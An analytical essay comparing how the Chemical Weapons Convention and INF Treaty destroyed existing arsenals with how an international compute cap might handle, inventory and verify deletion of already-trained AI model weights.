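# Destroying Existing Stockpiles: What the Chemical Weapons Convention and the INF Treaty Show About Retiring Trained AI Models

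## What the two treaties destroyed, and what is being asked about AI models

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty) obliged governments to destroy weapons they already owned. Many other arms control agreements only limit how many weapons a state may hold, or forbid it to build new ones. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years. Members of the CWC took 26 years to destroy the chemical arsenals they had declared.

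Both cases are relevant to proposals from several research groups for an international limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers have already trained models with more computing power than some of these limits would allow. Negotiators would have to decide what happens to those models and, if they chose destruction, how one government could verify that another had carried it out.

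### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The CWC took effect in 1997. Its first article, as reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, commits each member "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons. The ban on stockpiling and retaining covered existing arsenals, so a member that declared chemical weapons became a *possessor state* and had to destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague. According to the OPCW's *Article IV* page, destruction had to begin within two years of the Convention taking effect for that state and finish by 2007, ten years after the Convention itself took effect. A one-time extension was possible (India's National Authority CWC, *Information About the Convention*). The United States finished last, when workers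 at a plant in Kentucky destroyed its final declared munition on 7 July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of chemical weapons, the OPCW (2023) announced, and 193 states had joined the Convention, while four had not.

That tonnage covers *declared stocks*, meaning what states had told the OPCW they held. Syria's declaration was incomplete. When Syria joined in 2013, Bashar al-Assad's government reported chemical weapons at 26 locations, but the OPCW has since said it has reason to believe there were about 100 more, AP (2026) reported. After Assad fell in 2024, the new government opened sites to inspectors, who found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026. In August an OPCW team verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such verification in Syria since 2014, the UN's disarmament chief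 said, as RTHK (2026) reported. In early November another team identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). The Convention remains in force and still had 193 members in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

### The INF Treaty

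Only two states negotiated the INF Treaty. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, nuclear or conventional, along with their launchers and support equipment. The main Soviet missile was the SS-20, a mobile weapon with three warheads, and NATO had responded to it by stationing the main American ones, the Pershing II and a ground-launched cruise missile, in Western Europe. The treaty text (Reagan Library, 1987) allowed 18 months to destroy missiles with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres and three years for the rest. Inspectors from each side watched the other carry out the destruction. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, the last declared SS-20 was destroyed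 on 11 May 1991, three weeks before the deadline, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles in total. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* records that the launchers and support structures had also been eliminated by 1 June.

The ban covered stored missiles as well as deployed ones. More than half of the missiles (430 American and 979 Soviet) were in storage or otherwise not deployed, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019). The ban did not cover the nuclear warheads, which both governments could adapt for other systems, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) notes.

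After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States treated twelve former republics as successors to the INF Treaty, and Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took an active part in carrying it out. The right to inspect on site expired in May 2001. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of having a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after Washington gave notice of withdrawal (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019).

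| | Chemical Weapons Convention | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Items declared | Chemical weapons that possessor states reported to the OPCW; 72,304.34 tonnes verified destroyed by July 2023 | Missiles, launchers and support equipment that the two sides listed as of 1 November 1987; 2,692 missiles destroyed |
| Deadline | 2007, with one extension possible | 1 December 1989 for ranges up to 1,000 km; 1 June 1991 for longer ranges |
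| Actual completion | 7 July 2023 for stocks declared by then; Syria is still destroying weapons found since | May 1991 for the last missiles |
| Verifier | OPCW inspectors | Each side's own inspectors and satellites |
| Present status | In force, 193 members | Lapsed on 2 August 2019 |

### What there is to destroy in an AI model

A trained AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, stored in files. Training starts from more or less random weights. A program feeds the model text, measures how far its output is from the desired output and adjusts every weight slightly, repeating this until the output is good. Anyone with the files and suitable chips can run the model, and no one can run it without the files. The developer of an *open* model publishes the weights for anyone to download, while the developer of a *closed* model keeps the files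 and sells access to the model over the internet. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the developer saves the weights at intervals so that a hardware failure does not wipe out the whole run. Each saved copy is called a *checkpoint*. A checkpoint from partway through training is a usable but less capable model, and its owner can resume training from it. Barnett adds that developers typically spread many instances of the weights across different chips during training, so ordinary practice produces many copies before the model has any users.

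*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁴, and a thousand such chips would need about 12 days. *Inference* is running the finished model, for example to answer questions or write code, and it needs far less hardware at any one time. According to Barnett, a frontier model may require 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few chips can then run it.

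A *compute cap* is an agreed upper limit on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require official approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects proposals with strict limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ to identify models with "systemic risk". The Act imposes legal duties on developers who cross that threshold but does not ban them from doing so.

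Compute appeals to these drafters because officials can count it. Large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few firms can make them. But compute is a rough measure of danger. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year, so a fixed cap allows steadily more capable models.

### Why a cap forces a choice about older models

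A compute cap restricts training, which a finished model no longer needs. If a cap took effect tomorrow, every existing model above it would keep running as before.

The INF Treaty covered production and destruction in separate articles. Article VI banned producing and flight-testing the missiles from the day the treaty took effect, while Articles IV and V required each side to destroy its existing missiles by fixed dates. Article I of the CWC bans both production and retention in a single sentence. A compute cap alone would be like Article VI without Articles IV and V, because it would restrict the training of new models but leave existing ones in place. Its negotiators would have to decide whether to require the destruction of existing models too. *Rollback* means requiring states or companies to give up things that already exist when a rule takes effect. *Grandfathering* means letting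 them keep those things while banning new ones.

The number of models a treaty would cover depends on its training compute threshold and on how long negotiations take. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶. The stricter threshold of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues favour would also cover DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10²⁴, and gpt-oss-120B, at roughly 5 × 10²⁴. The weights of both models are public. Nobody can recall weights once they are released, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, so these models cannot be rolled back in the treaty sense.

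Grandfathering lets people and firms keep the tools they rely on, and governments avoid a fight with the owners. Scher and colleagues would let existing models stay in use, and so would Barnett, who says this depends on today's systems not being catastrophically dangerous.

The case for rollback gets stronger as that condition weakens. A cap that spares older models also freezes the ranking of developers on the day it takes effect, because those who trained above the line keep models that nobody else may match. A state that is behind therefore has little reason to sign. Distillation, in which a developer uses the outputs of a large "teacher" model to train a smaller one, could also undermine such a cap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on a developer who trains a teacher above a threshold, never releases it, and sells a distilled model that falls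 below the threshold. Under grandfathering, the teacher could be an old model that its owner holds legally.

So the disagreement is largely about timing. If governments agree a cap before anyone has trained a model too dangerous to leave running, grandfathering may be good enough, which is why Scher and colleagues want an early halt. If governments agree the cap afterwards, the dangerous model is grandfathered too. Barnett doubts that rollback would then be feasible. He argues that other states could not verify that a developer had deleted every copy, and that governments would have to monitor inference instead.

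### Model M

For comparison with the treaties, suppose a company trained a closed model, Model M, above the cap before the cap took effect. Its weights take up 1 terabyte. The company saved 200 checkpoints and serves customers from copies of the finished model in ten data centres. A rival state holds an equivalent model, and neither government will give up its own unless it is confident that the other has done the same.

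If each checkpoint is as large as the finished model and each data centre stores one copy, the company holds 210 terabytes of weights, which would fit on eleven 20-terabyte hard drives. The true number of copies is higher, because every group of chips that serves customers loads the weights into its own memory.

Suppose the two governments choose rollback and must retire both M and its rival. Which features of the chemical and missile cases carry over to a file that anyone with access can copy? The main points of comparison are cost, pace and verification.

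The CWC made each possessor state pay for destroying its own weapons and, as a rule, for the inspectors as well. Deleting M would cost the company almost nothing in labour or equipment, but it would lose the income from ten data centres' worth of customers and the money it spent on a training run that the cap now forbids it to repeat.

Destruction took three years under the INF Treaty and 26 under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so neither treaty alone shows how long destruction takes. A technician could erase 210 terabytes in a few days at most, so any delay in retiring M would have other causes, such as customers needing time to move to another model or governments refusing to act until the other side does.

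The biggest difference between destroying a missile and deleting a file is in verification. When American inspectors watched Soviet crews destroy an SS-20, they knew the Soviet Union had one fewer and could subtract it from the lists the two sides had exchanged. Inspectors who watched the company erase all 210 copies of M would know those copies were gone, but not whether an employee or the rival's intelligence service had made another the year before. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of AI model weights "an unsolved problem".

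## Deciding what must go and counting it

Before destruction could start, negotiators had to write a rule that officials could use to decide whether an owner must give up a particular object. The owners then had to list everything the rule covered. Under the CWC, whether a chemical is covered depends on what its owner intends to do with it. Under the INF Treaty, whether a missile was covered depended on its range and whether it was launched from the ground.

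### Purpose in one treaty, range in the other

Article II of the CWC treats a toxic chemical, and the ingredients for making it, as a chemical weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack. The drafters needed this exception because many poisons have ordinary uses. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, but chemical companies now use it to make plastics, so a plastics factory can legally keep a tank of the same gas that would be a weapon in an artillery shell.

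Unlike a fixed list, a rule based on purpose also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. Its weakness is that inspectors have to infer the purpose from the kind and amount of chemical on the site.

The Convention sorts declared weapons into three categories that determine when they must be destroyed. Category 1 covers weapons based on chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. Category 2 covers weapons based on other toxic chemicals, such as phosgene. Category 3 covers unfilled shells and equipment designed for chemical attack. Members may keep small amounts of Category 1 chemicals for research, medicine and protective work such as testing gas masks.

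The INF Treaty identified the missiles it banned by range and type, without a test of purpose. The U.S. Department of State's *INF Treaty* (1987) reproduces the definitions, which split the banned missiles into "intermediate-range" ones, able to fly more than 1,000 kilometres, and "shorter-range" ones. Article III named the eight existing types: three American (Pershing II, Pershing IA and the BGM-109G cruise missile) and five Soviet (SS-20, SS-4, SS-5, SS-12 and SS-23). For a ballistic missile not on that list, range meant the greatest distance its owner had tested it to. For a cruise missile, range meant how far it could fly before running out of fuel.

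Other rules prevented arguments about individual missiles. If an owner had flight-tested or deployed one missile for weapon delivery, every missile of its type counted as a weapon. If one missile was intermediate-range, every missile of its type counted as intermediate-range. When crews stored a ballistic missile in separate stages, the longest stage counted as a whole missile. A launch canister of the kind used for intermediate-range missiles also counted as a missile, unless its owner could prove to the other side that it did not contain one.

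The INF Treaty's ban on support structures and equipment covered any fixed shelter or vehicle unique to the banned systems. It also covered full-size dummy missiles used for training, which could not fly but might have looked real to an observer. Article X required the two sides to eliminate two missile types they had tested but never deployed, the American Pershing IB and the Soviet SSC-X-4, and gave them only six months to do so.

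The definition left out missiles launched from ships, submarines and aircraft, whatever their range. The treaty also exempted missiles built solely to intercept objects in the air or in space, and it let each side keep up to 35 fixed launchers for research rockets and put a few missiles on static display. These exemptions depended mostly on physical features that an inspector could check, such as whether a launcher was fixed at a declared research site.

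### Why zero is easier to police than a number

The INF negotiators considered limits before they settled on a ban. Reagan proposed in 1981 that both sides scrap their main missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. In late 1985 the United States proposed a limit of 140 launchers in Europe. At Reykjavik in October 1986, the two leaders agreed on a worldwide ceiling of 100 warheads for each side, with none in Europe. The two sides did not agree to a total ban until 1987.

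The Reykjavik ceiling would have allowed the Soviet Union 33 SS-20s, at three warheads per missile. A satellite photograph of one SS-20 on a Siberian road would not have shown a breach. American analysts would have had to find 34 and establish that they had not counted any missile twice. The INF Treaty banned the missiles entirely, so once the three years allowed for destruction had passed, a single confirmed SS-20 was a violation.

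Until then the two sides had to count, and the treaty set an interim ceiling of 200 warheads on each side's intermediate-range missiles after 29 months. To make counting easier, it required every intermediate-range missile to be in a listed deployment area, at a listed support facility, or in transit between such places. A journey could last no more than 25 days, and the owner had to report it within 48 hours of its end, giving the missile's position for at least every fourth day. A missile in the wrong place was therefore a violation even while its owner could still legally possess it.

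A total ban is easy to police only if inspectors can recognise the banned item. The Soviet Union went on building the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. The second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American agency that ran the inspections. American inspectors won the right to measure what left the Soviet factory because they could not tell the two missiles apart by sight.

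### What an inspector sees under a compute cap

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is also a total ban, since it allows no new models above the line. But an inspector who finds a model running in a data centre sees chips, files and the model's answers to questions, none of which shows how much compute went into training. A developer can train two models of identical size, one on each side of the cap, with files that look the same. The inspector would need training logs, records of which chips ran for how long, or the help of someone who was present during training.

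Strong performance is also weak evidence that a developer broke the training cap. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for inference, cites four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for reaching frontier capability while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model (train it further on a narrower set of examples), reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use more compute when the model runs. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10²⁴ in a system that samples many answers and reasons at length.

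Leaving old models in use makes identification harder still. If inspectors find a model above the cap that a developer secretly trained after the treaty took effect, the developer can claim that it predates the treaty. This defence would not have worked under the INF Treaty after 1991, because an old SS-20 was as illegal as a new one.

Negotiators could recover much of the advantage of a total ban by drawing up a fixed list of existing models on the day the treaty takes effect. Each owner would run its models through a hash function, a standard program that turns a file of any size into a short code, and submit the codes. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one number in the file gives a different one. Any model above the cap without a matching code would then be suspect. This would work best for closed models, because anyone can legally download an open model and adjust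 it slightly, and the adjusted copy's code would not be on the list.

Grandfathering would therefore need an inventory so that exempt models can be recognised, just as rollback would need one for destruction.

### How the treaties counted

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged their first lists when they signed the INF Treaty, six months before it took effect. Each government therefore knew what the other would have to destroy before either had to destroy anything. The lists gave the number of missiles and launchers at each site, the site's coordinates to the second, and the dimensions of each missile type. The entry for Greenham Common, an air base in Britain, listed 101 cruise missiles, 29 launchers and seven training canisters.

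Both governments updated the lists on 1 June 1988 and corrected the site diagrams. Starting 30 days later, each side had 60 days for *baseline inspections*, which tested the lists against what stood on the ground. Harahan gives these figures:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles declared | 846 | 1,846 |
| Launchers declared | 289 | 825 |
| All items declared, including support equipment | 2,332 | 5,439 |
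| Sites declared | 31 | 130 |
| Baseline inspections by the other side | 31 | 114 |

For the first inspection, an American team flew from Frankfurt to Moscow on 1 July 1988. After waiting at least four hours, its leader announced that he wanted to see the SS-20 base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus. His hosts then had nine hours to get the team there. The base commander briefed the inspectors with a site diagram and exact numbers, and they spent about eight of their permitted 24 hours checking them. The team leader wrote a report in English and Russian, and both sides signed it.

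Inspectors could look inside any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold the smallest item on the list, so each side had to know the exact size of the other's equipment. An American team visited six elimination sites, picked one missile, one launcher and one piece of related equipment of each type at random, and measured them without relying on the declared figures. Those measurements became the standard for all later American inspections. A Soviet team did the same with American missiles.

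The lists held 7,771 items, and inspectors recorded 7,681 of them during the baseline period. Part of the gap may come from the missile plant at Votkinsk, which had no baseline inspection, and from missiles that Soviet crews began destroying on 22 July. Harahan doesn't say how many corrections the inspectors made. The tables of December 1987 add up to 859 American and 1,752 Soviet missiles. The changes between those tables and the updated lists don't measure errors, because the update came seven months later and the tables may have left out types that the sides had tested but never deployed.

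The strongest sign that the lists were accurate is that the two sides declared 2,692 missiles in June 1988 and had destroyed exactly that number by 1991. But this match could not reveal a missile that its owner had never declared.

Each side also had to report changes to its lists every six months and notify the other within 48 hours of destroying an item. At any point during the three years, American officials could subtract the missiles their inspectors had seen destroyed from the original Soviet total and compare the result with what remained at each base.

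Under the CWC, a new member declares to the OPCW whether it has chemical weapons, where they are and how much of each kind it holds. Inspectors then visit the storage sites to check the stocks against the declaration. They have to check weights as well as numbers, because some states kept part of their stock as liquid in large containers. Members must also declare the factories that made the weapons, and Scher and colleagues put the number declared at 97. The duty to declare comes with joining, regardless of what a state's neighbours hold, and no member receives a rival's list in exchange for its own.

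### How current proposals treat existing models

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts any training of a model created before the agreement as "post-training", and no post-training run may exceed 10²³ FLOP. The drafters aimed this rule at models with public weights. They estimate that between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP existed in mid-2025, many of them open. They argue that governments cannot stop people from using the open models but can stop large modifications, which need many chips.

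The limit of 10²³ FLOP is about 3 per cent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the drafters' figures, a cluster of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, performs 10²² FLOP in about a week, so it would take about ten weeks to reach the limit.

The limit applies to each run, however, and the article on training has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no report, so an owner could make ten runs just under that threshold and put nearly 10²³ FLOP into an old model without reporting it. Larger runs need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. An alternative version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is looser, because a run counts as approved if the new international agency does not reply within 30 days.

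Both versions require each state to submit a register within 120 days, giving the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in all its larger clusters. No corresponding article requires a register of models. The drafters are trying to make secret training impossible, which would leave no illegal models to find. But if a state did train a model secretly, inspectors would have no list of older models to compare it with.

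The scheme in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which considers how to check that nobody is doing banned AI research, would also permit inference on existing models. If an existing model is good enough to help with the banned research, inspectors would have to check what people ask it to do, and the paper suggests running automatic classifiers over prompts and outputs. Because inference takes few chips, this would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored virtually every relevant cluster.

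Scher and colleagues defend setting their cap below the level of today's best models by citing earlier treaties that set limits below what the parties already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and the 1991 START treaty limited American and Soviet nuclear forces. Both treaties also made the parties give up the excess. The naval treaty listed by name the ships they had to scrap, and START obliged each side to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. These precedents support a low cap, but they also support rollback, which the draft does not require.

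The drafters stop short for practical reasons. They want to preserve the economic value of running existing models, and they expect models around their threshold to be safe with 2025 algorithms.

Another argument for rollback is that existing models speed up work on their successors. *AI Breakout Time*, a post on the LessWrong forum, points out that they already help researchers fine-tune systems and improve training methods, and uses this to argue for a low pause threshold. The same reasoning counts against leaving the strongest models in use, since a state that broke the treaty could use its old model to help build the next one.

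Open models are the main obstacle to any such rule. If the best freely downloadable model is as capable as Model M, deleting M would destroy its owner's business without limiting what a would-be cheat could do. Rollback makes sense only for closed models that are clearly ahead of the open ones, so the threshold for destroying models may have to be well above the threshold for training new ones.

Negotiators could base that line on capabilities instead of a compute threshold. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, and they use compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Existing models, however, can be tested. Negotiators could test the closed models that both sides declare and list by name those that must go, as the naval negotiators did with ships. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it cannot prove that the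 model lacks one, so owners and rivals would dispute any model that passed.

### A register for Model M

Suppose negotiators put Model M on the list, and the company must declare everything that belongs to the model. Suppose also that M took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the cap is 10²⁴. The company saved its 200 checkpoints at equal intervals of 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. It also holds six fine-tuned versions of M, each a full 1-terabyte file, and 30 *adapters*, which are small files of adjustments that a program applies to M's weights to suit it to a particular task. The company has also trained two smaller models on M's outputs, using 8 × 10²³ FLOP each.

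| Item | Files | Total size | Trained above the cap? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights, one copy per data centre | 10 | 10 TB | Yes | Destroy |
| Checkpoints 5 to 200 | 196 | 196 TB | Yes | Destroy |
| Checkpoints 1 to 4 | 4 | 4 TB | No | Destroy, if all checkpoints of M count as M |
| Fine-tuned versions | 6 | 6 TB | Yes, counting M's own training | Destroy |
| Adapters | 30 | 0.03 TB | No | Destroy, as equipment unique to M |
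| Smaller models trained on M's outputs | 2 | 0.2 TB | No | Open to negotiation |

The register comes to 248 files and about 216 terabytes.

The company saved the first four checkpoints before training passed 10²⁴ FLOP, so it could fairly argue that a new model with the same amount of training would be legal. Under the INF Treaty, every missile of a banned type counted, and the same rule would suit M's checkpoints. If the company kept these four, it would always have a reason to hold files that look like M, and inspectors would have to work out which checkpoint each file was.

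Adapters resemble the INF Treaty's support equipment. They are useless without M, so the company would lose nothing by deleting them too, but they would make a secretly kept copy of M more useful. The general software that runs M would stay because it also runs permitted models, just as the INF Treaty spared vehicles that were not unique to the banned missiles.

The two smaller models are the hardest to decide on. Each was trained with less compute than the cap allows, but each learned some of M's ability. A ban on every model trained on M's outputs would also cover models that customers had trained on M's answers, and perhaps models trained on web pages that contain text written by M, so nobody could list them all. A workable compromise would be to destroy M and require the company to declare the smaller models, along with their size, their training compute and M's role in training them.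 Inspectors could then test them, and negotiators could add any that proved too capable to the list for destruction.

Each entry would need the file's hash, its location, the person responsible for it, and the earlier model or checkpoint it came from. Copies in backup storage and at outside cloud providers would need entries as well. Inspectors cannot tell what encrypted files contain, so one solution, based on the INF rule on canisters, would be to count any encrypted file large enough to hold M as a copy of M unless the company proved otherwise.

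Baseline inspectors would visit each location, compute the hash of every listed file and compare it with the register. They should also test whether the declared file is M, since a company could register a worthless file under M's name. They could load a randomly chosen copy onto chips they controlled, give it a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with the ones customers were getting from M, with randomness in the outputs switched off in both cases. This test would serve the same purpose as measuring missiles at the elimination sites.

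A full register could also help thieves, since it would give the location of every copy of a valuable model. The INF lists carried a similar risk because they gave the position of every missile base, but an SS-20 is much harder to steal than model weights, which can be copied onto a portable drive. The two governments could reduce the danger by exchanging only the hashes when they sign. The hashes would commit each side to a fixed list without revealing the weights or their locations. The governments could exchange the locations when the treaty takes effect, shortly before the first inspectors arrive.

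## Taking weapons and models out of service

The INF Treaty treated taking a missile out of use and destroying it as separate steps. The two sides had 90 days to bring every deployed shorter-range missile to an elimination site, but 18 months to finish destroying them. While a missile waited at the site, its owner could no longer fire it at short notice. With an AI model the gap can be much longer, because a company can switch a model off in a day and keep the weights for decades.

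### From the base to the elimination site

The INF Treaty's strictest removal rules applied to shorter-range missiles. According to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, each side had to move all its deployed shorter-range missiles, and all their launchers, to elimination sites by the end of August 1988 and hold them there until crews destroyed them. Each side had until June 1989 to move the missiles it had in storage. Missiles and launchers had to go to different sites, at least 1,000 kilometres apart. A government that changed its mind partway through would have had to bring them back together over that distance, which would have given the other side time to detect the move by satellite.

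Some of these missiles may have been destroyed long after their removal. Soviet crews destroyed their first SS-12 at Saryozek, in Kazakhstan, in August 1988 and their last SS-23 on 27 October 1989, according to *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), a status report by the US On-Site Inspection Agency. The second date is almost 14 months after the removal deadline for deployed missiles.

Intermediate-range missiles could stay at their bases longer, as long as each side kept within the interim ceilings, but the owner had to remove them in complete units. The United States had to remove a whole battery of Pershing IIs or a whole flight of cruise missiles at a time, and the Soviet Union a whole regiment of SS-20s, with two or three battalions. Some bases therefore emptied early, and the other side could check them while the rest were still operating. If the owner had been free to take a few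 missiles from each base, every base could have kept operating with a reduced force until the last months.

To destroy an SS-20 regiment, the Soviet Union had to notify the United States at least 30 days before the work began, giving the date, the elimination site, the base the missiles were coming from and the airport where American inspectors should arrive. The regiment then had to reach the site within the usual 25-day limit. A missile could not travel there on its own launcher, because the treaty classed any intermediate-range missile outside a deployment area as non-deployed. A launcher could carry a non-deployed missile only for repair or for destruction by firing. American inspectors met the missiles at the elimination site.

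The treaty also required each side to close its bases. The owner first had to remove the missiles, launchers and equipment, demolish the missile shelters and other listed structures where they stood, and end all training, repair and storage connected with the missiles. It then notified the other side, which had 60 days from the scheduled closing date to send a team for a *close-out inspection*. If no team came in that time, the base counted as closed. An owner that wanted to reuse the base for a permitted type of missile had to give 30 days' notice and state the purpose.

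These closures affected seven countries besides the two parties. Harahan records American sites in West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy and Britain, and Soviet sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. According to the On-Site Inspection Agency, by June 1994 American teams had made 100 close-out inspections of Soviet sites, and Soviet teams had made 27 of American sites. Each side had declared more sites than that, but production plants were exempt from close-out inspections, and a team that had made its baseline visit after a site's closing date could not return for one.

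Inspectors could still return to former bases at short notice for 13 years. The treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year after that. By June 1994, according to the agency, each side had used all 105 inspections allowed in the first six years, even though the last declared missile had been eliminated three years earlier.

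### Chemical weapons that could not travel, and some that had to

The United States destroyed most of its chemical weapons where they were stored. The prospect of trains carrying nerve agent past American towns alarmed residents and members of Congress, and in 1988 the Army decided to destroy each depot's stock on site. The defence authorisation law of October 1994 forbids the Secretary of Defense to move stockpiled chemical munitions out of the state where they are located. The Army did move about 100,000 nerve agent shells from West Germany in 1990, taking them by road, rail and sea to Johnston Atoll, a small American island in the Pacific, where it had built a destruction plant.

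The eight mainland depots were in eight different states, so the law in effect required a separate plant at each. Workers had to keep guarding and maintaining ageing munitions until their depot's plant was ready, which took longest in Kentucky. The ban removed the risk of an accident on a public railway, but it left every community near a depot with its stockpile for longer.

After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical arsenal, and Syria joined the CWC. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of them bulk liquids, including ingredients for sarin that the army had not yet mixed. A destruction plant would have taken too long to build in Syria, and fighters in the civil war might have captured it along with its contents.

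The CWC forbids its members to transfer chemical weapons to anyone, which made it legally difficult to move Syria's chemicals abroad. The UN Security Council dealt with this in Resolution 2118, which authorised other states to take possession of the chemicals, transport them and destroy them. In November 2013, after street protests, Albania refused to host the destruction. The United States instead installed two portable units on the *Cape Ray*, a cargo ship, to neutralise the chemicals (break them down with water and other reagents).

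| Step in Syria | Date set | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Disable declared production and mixing equipment | 1 November 2013 | Met, one day early |
| Ship out the most dangerous chemicals | 31 December 2013 | Missed; the first load left the port of Latakia on 7 January 2014 |
| Ship out the remaining chemicals | 5 February 2014 | Missed; the last load left on 23 June |
| Destroy everything | 30 June 2014 | Missed; the *Cape Ray* finished on 18 August, and plants on land in January 2016 |

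By the end of January only about 4 per cent of the chemicals had left Syria. The Syrian government blamed the danger of attacks on the road to the coast and asked for more protective equipment, while the American delegate at the OPCW accused the government of stalling. About 8 per cent of the chemicals were still in the country when a new target date passed in late April.

The crew of the *Cape Ray* neutralised about 600 tonnes of chemicals at sea in the Mediterranean. Nearly all of it was an ingredient of sarin, and about 20 tonnes was mustard agent. Commercial plants in Finland, Britain and the United States handled most of the rest. Destruction therefore finished 18 months late, but this mattered far less than the shipping date, because after 23 June 2014 the Assad government no longer held any of the chemicals it had declared. The remaining delay was at companies in peaceful countries.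 The operation could not remove chemicals that Syria had left out of its declaration.

Neither the American nor the Syrian method can be copied directly for AI models. Ships carried Syria's chemicals away and left empty tanks behind, but a company that moves a model to a destruction site sends a copy and then has to delete the original. For a time it must account for two files, plus any data that network equipment stored along the way. Destroying a file also requires no plant. The sensible rule is therefore to delete weights where they are stored, just as crews demolished shelters in place under the INF Treaty.

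### How models leave service now

AI developers already withdraw models routinely, for commercial reasons. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, publishes its rules in *Model deprecations*. A model becomes *deprecated* when the company names a replacement and assigns a retirement date, although Mythos Preview has been deprecated since June 2026 and its date is still to be announced. Customers can keep using a deprecated model until it is retired, after which their requests return an error. The company promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and it emails customers who are using the model on its own service.

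The company also lists past announcements with their dates, from which the actual notice periods follow.

| Claude models | Announced | Retired | Notice in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and Instant | 4 September 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 63 |
| 2, 2.1 and Sonnet 3 | 21 January 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 181 |
| Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
| Sonnet 3.5 | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 76 |
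| Sonnet 3.7 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 |
| Haiku 3.5 | 19 December 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 62 |
| Haiku 3 | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 60 |
| Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |
| Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 (planned) | 60 |

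Notice periods varied a good deal until late 2025 and have since settled at the promised minimum. Customers get an earlier hint because the company gives each active model an earliest retirement date, usually about a year after release.

These dates apply only to platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon sets its own schedule for Bedrock, as does Google for the version of Claude it manages on its cloud, so a model can be retired on one platform and still be available on another. A treaty would have to define "out of service" as withdrawn by every provider that holds a copy.

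A model can be retired without being deleted. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic commits to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in line with their number, while storing the weights costs very little by comparison. It says it hopes to make past models available again.

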